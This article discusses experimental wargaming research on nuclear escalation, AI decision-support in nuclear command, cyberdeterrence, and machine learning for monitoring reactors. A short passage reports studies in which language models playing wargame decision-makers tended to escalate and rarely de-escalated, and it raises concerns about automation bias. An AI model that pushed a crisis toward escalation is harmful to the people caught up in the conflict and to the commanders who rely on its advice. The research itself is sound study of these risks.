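In a 2019 letter to Science, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, argued that people can learn little about international conflict from data from the public, because experts make the decisions. Playing more games would not answer this objection. Reddie told Popular Science that he was not sure the researchers were wrong, but that theirs was "a testable theory" and they had no data to support it.

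The team gave a fuller answer in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* (Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020), which Goldblum co-authored. They treated the difference between experts and others as an experimental question, and cited research showing that both groups have biases, though perhaps different ones. They also argued that an experimental wargame does not need to predict behavior, because it compares two conditions within the same game.

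That second argument works only if tailored weapons affect experts and ordinary players similarly. If experts used nuclear weapons less often in both conditions, the comparison could still hold. But if tailored weapons made ordinary players more likely to use nuclear weapons and had no effect on experts, or the reverse, the result would not apply to leaders.

SIGNAL's data cannot rule this out. Players reported their education, their knowledge of nuclear issues and any work in national security, and none of these made a significant difference to whether a game went nuclear. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of using nuclear weapons first, though this was significant only at the looser 10% level. But each additional player with national security experience raised a game's odds of high-yield nuclear use by about 40%, significant at the 5% level. With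 so many comparisons, some would reach that level by chance.

These measures are also a poor way to identify the senior policymakers RAND had in mind, since someone can work in national security without being one. The models in the article also do not test whether tailored weapons affected experts differently. Such a test would need even more data, about 12,000 games split equally between experts and others, to detect a difference between the groups as large as the 24% effect.

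Some specialists did play the board version of SIGNAL. Lakkaraju and Reddie (2019), in *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis*, listed 50 board games at four events, including 17 with members of the Project on Nuclear Issues and affiliated professionals. Comparing those games with the online ones would not isolate the effect of expertise, because board players talked face to face for up to four hours, while online players typed to strangers for about one.

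Other research gives some support to RAND's objection on nuclear questions. Reddie and Goldblum cited work by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer that found elites and the public generally differ little. But Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that they do differ on nuclear weapons, partly because the public knows little about the subject and rarely thinks about it. Reddie still listed the choice between elite and non-elite players as an open question in his 2024 slides, *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*.

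### Later analysis

Reinhardt and colleagues suggested two reasons why tailored weapons made no significant difference in the game. Both nuclear players had the same arsenal, which may have canceled out any advantage, or having nuclear weapons at all may matter more than which kind. They also looked at how long games stayed non-nuclear and found that, among games with some conflict, those with tailored weapons generally escalated faster. This fits the larger effect before the last round, but it comes from the same project's data, and they labeled it preliminary and for illustration only.

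Goldblum and Reddie invited others to repeat the study or change the game. The team published the rules in a manual and the article's data online so that outside groups could do either, but none appears to have repeated the study. *Testing the Firebreak* (2026), an experimental study of low-yield weapons in India and Pakistan, examines a closely related question but does not repeat SIGNAL.

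## How does she propose to study AI and other new military technologies?

Goldblum wants to study new military technologies the way she studied tailored nuclear weapons, with wargames that people play many times under two conditions. She argues that nobody has enough data to say how AI would affect a conflict, and that experiments could supply some. She has said little about AI in public. Her main proposal is one sentence in the 2023 Lawfare article she wrote with Reddie, and she has made no known forecast of AI catastrophe.

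### Why one game is not enough

Goldblum and Reddie distinguish three uses of wargames. Teachers use them to make ideas such as deterrence concrete. Officials and experts use them to explore a problem, such as how missile defenses might change decisions in the Baltic region. Researchers use them for analysis, collecting data to answer a specific question. Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often draw analytical conclusions from games built for exploration.

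Even a game played only once can be useful for exploration. At the Hoover Institution's *Women of Wargaming* (2025), a panel on which Goldblum spoke, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice recalled a 1989 exercise about a nuclear strike on the United States. She said that remembering it on September 11, 2001, prompted her to contact Vladimir Putin, so that the American and Russian militaries would not keep raising their alert levels in response to each other. She got a useful idea from the exercise, but she could not have learned from it how likely such a spiral was.

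To estimate how a new technology affects the likelihood of nuclear use, researchers need to play a game repeatedly, both with the technology and without it. Suppose a crisis turns nuclear in 30% of games with or without the technology. If researchers play only once each way, there is a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) that exactly one of the two games turns nuclear. The technology would then wrongly appear either to raise the risk or to lower it, with equal probability. A series of games does not solve this if the organizers keep changing the design, which Goldblum and Reddie say happened with a series called DEGRE.

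Traditional games also often rely on a "white cell", a group of nonplayers who decide what each move leads to. Goldblum and Reddie worry that these umpires influence the result, and at worst steer it toward what a sponsor wants. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist who directs Hoover's wargaming program, gave the panel some evidence of this from her time at the Naval War College, where experts judged the effects of cyberattacks in classified games. When she later reviewed their judgments, she found they all leaned in one direction, although nobody really knew what the effects would be.

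Experimental games use fixed rules instead of umpires. This makes them repeatable, but designers still have to write their beliefs about a technology into the rules. Goldblum acknowledged this on the panel. She said researchers can test several versions of a technology or make its performance partly random, but that randomness also requires an assumption about what the technology does.

### The AI experiment

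Goldblum and Reddie's worked example concerns hypersonic weapons, with a nuclear first strike as the outcome. On AI, they write only that assessing the risk of decision-support algorithms in nuclear command and control requires comparing escalation with and without them. These algorithms advise human commanders, for instance by assessing a threat or recommending a response. Applied to AI, the article's rules would give an experiment roughly like this:

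1. Researchers design a crisis between nuclear-armed countries, and software that advises the players.
2. They randomly assign players to games with the software (the treatment) or without it (the control). This keeps cautious players, for example, from ending up mostly in one condition.
3. They keep everything else the same, including the map, the weapons and the intelligence reports. If the software also brought players new intelligence, researchers could not tell whether the intelligence or the advice had changed their decisions.
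4. They run each version many times and record every decision.
5. They compare how often the two sets of games escalate, for instance to nuclear use.

If players used nuclear weapons in 30 of 100 control games and 45 of 100 treatment games, the estimated effect would be an increase of 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 28. That would be evidence that the software raised the risk in this game, but the size of the increase would remain very uncertain.

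The result would also depend on the software the researchers chose, since an adviser that usually recommends attacking will probably produce more attacks. Schneider handles a similar problem with cyber weapons by running separate versions of a game in which the weapons work perfectly, moderately well or not at all. For AI, researchers could compare cautious, balanced and aggressive advisers with the same control group. That would require four conditions instead of two and about twice as many games, or roughly 6,000 based on the estimate for SIGNAL.

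### How realistic does the game have to be?

On The Risk Calculus, Goldblum argued that experimental games do not have to simulate a conflict as fully as other wargames do, because researchers "only need to measure the change in behavior" that one variable causes. She conceded that other features of the game may influence players, but expected them to bias the comparison less.

She is right when the game's bias adds the same number of points with and without AI advice. Suppose AI advice would raise the chance of nuclear use in a real crisis from 10% to 15%, but players take nuclear weapons less seriously than leaders do, which adds 20 points to both figures. The game would then show an increase from 30% to 35%. The five-point difference is correct, although both levels are too high. The odds ratio, the measure used for SIGNAL's main results, would still be wrong, at 1.26 instead of 1.59.

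The argument fails if the game's artificial features change how players respond to the AI. Players who know nobody will die might follow a computer's advice more readily than a president would. If that added another 10 points in the treatment games only, the game would show an increase from 30% to 45%, three times the true effect. The game could also understate the effect, for example if players ignored the adviser because they suspected the researchers had rigged it.

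Designers can therefore simplify some features more safely than others. A crude model of the economy probably affects both conditions about equally, but unrealistic time pressure may not. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) warns that AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A game that gave players an hour for every decision could miss both dangers. A chapter that Goldblum co-wrote with Reddie and others is more cautious than her podcast remark. They call realism essential to a wargame's validity and warn that a simplified game may leave out details that change how people behave.

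Researchers can test some artificial features directly. Emma Barrosa, a Stanford student on the Hoover panel, used the computer version of SIGNAL to study whether players act differently when they expect publicity. She told some of her 18 groups that their game would stay secret and filmed the others, who understood that the recording would be public. Her initial data showed no difference in the use of tactical nuclear weapons, though the private groups seemed less cooperative. Eighteen groups are too few to rule out a difference. Researchers would have to vary both the artificial feature and the AI advice in the same experiment to check Goldblum's claim about AI.

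### Other wargames with AI

Schneider had five commercially available language models play strategic decision-makers in wargames (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said, according to Futurism. She began these games in 2024, so the results may not apply to current models. Rautenbach reports that other researchers also found language models prone to escalation in simulated nuclear wargames.

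Goldblum has not endorsed these conclusions, and they do not answer her and Reddie's question of how software changes human decisions. If a model that escalates when it plays alone were used as an adviser, the harm it did could depend on whether commanders ignored its advice or deferred to it.

Rautenbach's own proposal is much closer to hers. He wants researchers to run repeated games with and without AI decision support, but he presents no results, and there are no known results from Goldblum either. He also points to an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology on AI in nuclear command systems, which he notes was not an experimental wargame.

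Goldblum is also interested in using AI in the game platform itself. She said on the podcast that combining AI with online games "opens up a new vista of inquiry", but did not explain what the AI would do. Software opponents could end the waiting that frustrated SIGNAL's players, but the designers would have to decide how those opponents behave, which would add another assumption to the experiment.

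### Sensors and cyberattacks

On the podcast, Goldblum warned that new "situational awareness technologies", which are not weapons but help a military see what is happening around it, could look like an attack and cause unintended escalation. She thinks wargames suit this problem better than surveys because imagining a new technology is different from encountering it during a conflict. She did not name a particular sensor or describe an experiment on one.

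Her work on cyberattacks has gone further. Letchford, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting*, list her as an external collaborator on a three-year Sandia project about a dilemma in deterrence. A threat can deter an opponent only if the opponent knows about it, but revealing a cyber weapon helps the opponent block or copy it. The team planned to vary whether the available threats were cyber or conventional, and vague or specific. It would then measure how often players made threats and how often the threats failed.

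Tantalus, the game that came out of the project, has three players who build up their countries' mining, infrastructure and manufacturing. According to Sandia Lab News' *Researchers develop tantalizing method to study cyberdeterrence* (2024), each round has four phases, in which players plan an action, threaten one another, revise their plans and then carry them out. A game lasts between 12 and 18 rounds, chosen at random, so players cannot save an attack for the last round as they could in SIGNAL.

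The revision phase is the main innovation. When a country does not attack, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a threat stopped it or it never planned to attack. Tantalus records each player's plan before any threats arrive, so researchers can see when someone drops a planned attack after being threatened. But under the rules described in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026), only players who face a relevant threat can revise their plans, so the game does not show how many would have changed their minds without a threat.

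Booth and Reddie analyzed 394 games with 1,090 players. Threats of cyberattack were less effective than nuclear threats. Players were as likely to abandon a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one, yet opponents made far fewer threats against cyberattacks. Booth and Reddie conclude that states may be neglecting an effective way to deter cyberattacks.

The finding that both kinds of attack are equally easy to deter calls for some caution. Booth and Reddie's article gives no margin of error, so a real difference could have gone undetected, as in SIGNAL. Players also chose which attacks to plan, and those who preferred cyberattacks may have responded to threats differently from the rest.

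Goldblum is not an author of that article. On the Hoover panel in March 2025, she described the dilemma and said the studies were still to come. She was also the academic adviser on a related project by Gabriel Kelvin, a Berkeley student. In *Contextualizing and Characterizing Cyber Deterrence*, Kelvin, Goldblum and colleagues recommend consistent retaliation against cyberattacks, arguing that attackers currently face a negligible risk of it.

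### AI in her nuclear research

Goldblum's most concrete published work with AI concerns nuclear reactors. *Multimodal Data Analytics for Nuclear Facility Monitoring* (Goldblum, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) discussed the use of sensor networks to detect weapons proliferation. *Classification of Nuclear Reactor Operations Using Spatial Importance and Multisensor Networks* (Tibbetts, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) tested whether machine learning could be used to determine from such a network's data whether a reactor was running.

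The team used data from 12 sensor units around a research reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory over about 40 weeks. The units measured things like temperature, pressure and magnetic fields, but not radiation. The team trained two models to classify the reactor as on or off in each ten-minute period. They then scored each unit by how much it helped or hurt the models, and used the scores to discard unhelpful data.

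With data from every unit, a simple statistical model was right 58% of the time, little better than guessing "off" every time, since the reactor was off for about 55% of the test data. A neural network was right 81% of the time. With data from only the selected units, the simple model's accuracy rose to 84% and the neural network's to 88%.

Both models relied on the units near the cooling tower, which makes physical sense because a running reactor must release heat. Tibbetts and colleagues wanted to make this kind of check possible. They argue that AI used in nuclear security must be explainable as well as accurate, so analysts can verify that it works as intended. This is one of the few positions on AI that Goldblum has put her name to.

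The experiment was easier than monitoring an uncooperative country would be. Oak Ridge's operators supplied records of the reactor's power, which the team used to train the models and check their results. Inspectors watching a secret reactor would have no such records. The team also did not test whether a model trained at one site works at another.
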